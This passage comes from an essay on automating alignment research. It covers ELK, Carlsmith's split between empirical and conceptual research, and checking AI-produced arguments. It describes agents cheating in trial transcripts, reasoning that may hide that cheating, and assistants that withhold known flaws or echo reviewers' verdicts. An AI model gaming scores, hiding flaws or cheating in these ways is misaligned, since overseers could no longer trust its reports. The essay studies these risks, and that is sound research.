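Some of ARC's other problems are not ready to hand to AI agents this way. Nobody has written down a precise conjecture for mechanistic anomaly detection, so an agent has nothing yet to prove or score. Winer says defining the behaviour to train towards requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of alignment research, and few people currently have both.

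An AI system could propose hundreds of formulations. Some would be easy to reject because they would fail on small networks whose workings people already understand. A formulation that passed these tests might still fail to distinguish guarding the diamond from forging the footage. People would have to judge that by argument, and the trials with numerical scores don't show how well AI systems do at this kind of work.

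### Research that people check by thinking about it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Empirical research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is work where neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so the main check is that "humans think about it". He considers this a comparatively weak check and expects more trouble when AI systems do conceptual research.

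Carlsmith's distinction depends on how people can test the research, not on how much conceptual thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because people could test it through predictions and mathematics. Inventing a better probe would count as empirical research, while deciding whether one of ARC's counterexamples is plausible would usually count as conceptual.

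One reader replied that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work that experiments do not check automatically. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating both measurements would only have reproduced the disagreement. The reader thought that researchers who reported the shorter time had measured how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between two cells, and had assumed that reabsorption removed it.

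The contestant whose language models ran the research found a similar error. To separate a method's lasting bias, b, from random error with variance σ², the models had run the method three times. A single run has an average squared error of b² + σ², while the average of three runs has

b² + σ²/3

Their code recorded this second quantity as b², so it counted a third of the random error as bias. As a result, at least one method failed a test for bias that it should have passed. The measurements were sound, and repeating them would have given the same wrong result. But a language model also wrote up the correction, so AI systems can sometimes find such errors as well as make them.

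ELK experiments are especially prone to this problem because a probe can score very well by tracking something other than truth. The detectors that may have recognized the name "Alice" are an example, and an agent told only to raise a detector's score would have had no reason to object to that shortcut.

Carlsmith answers that people could test the reader's claim about neurotransmitters once someone had proposed it. The reader didn't think this settled the matter, because people can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing something, but can't verify that nothing is missing when it says the paper looks fine. The reader had already seen language models fail to mention a conceptual confusion in work presented to them.

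The builder-breaker game has the same asymmetry. An AI breaker could be very useful because people can examine any counterexample it finds. But if it finds none, that is weak evidence for the builder's strategy unless people know how good the breaker is and whether it reports everything it notices.

Carlsmith grants that such problems matter but thinks they affect many fields, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. Another reader was less hopeful, because companies can ultimately use measures such as revenue to judge whether AI is becoming more capable, while alignment may depend on fallible human judgement throughout. This matters for ELK because a human simulator that customers never detect could sell as well as a direct translator.

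Christiano also doubts that AI will remove the need for human ideas in time. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance. Even very competent systems may struggle to divide up the work when time is short, and people may not understand solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them. He argues that researchers could do much of the thinking about new approaches in advance, in case existing methods fail.

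### Trusting an AI system's argument about honesty

Suppose an AI assistant proposes a new training method and gives a long argument that it always produces a direct translator. The argument uses concepts that people only partly understand, and the assistant knows of a flaw in it. When people ask whether the argument is sound, the assistant could answer from what it knows or say what careful reviewers would conclude. If its developers trained it on reviewers' verdicts, both ways of answering would earn the same reward wherever the reviewers were right. To rely on the assistant's answer, people would already need a solution to ELK, which is what the argument was supposed to provide.

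People can avoid this circularity when they can check the output without trusting the assistant, as with a proof that Lean accepts or a specific counterexample. The problem remains when they rely on the assistant to tell them that a definition captures honesty or that no counterexample exists. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one participant suggested the modest goal of getting an AI system to raise the considerations it already knows about, which is the ELK problem applied to a research assistant.

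Anthropic hopes to extend automation, in stages, to research that lacks clear scores. Researchers would first use agents to find better weak-to-strong methods on tasks with clear scores, then use those methods to train agents to evaluate tasks without clear scores. This would work only if the methods still worked where nobody could check the answers, and success on the scored tasks does not establish that they would.

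Researchers already depend on AI systems to check other AI systems. In the second trial, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning, but it acknowledges that future models' reasoning might not reveal them. Christiano also worries that people may be unable to tell whether AI assistants are reporting real threats or "crying wolf".

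Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can help with the rest of alignment research through a huge amount of testing. For example, agents could plant flaws in thousands of arguments about ELK, have another AI system review them, and count how many it reported. A reviewer that missed many would be unreliable, and one that found nearly all of them would be more trustworthy on flaws of that kind. But a reviewer that reported only the flaws people could recognize would score just as well.
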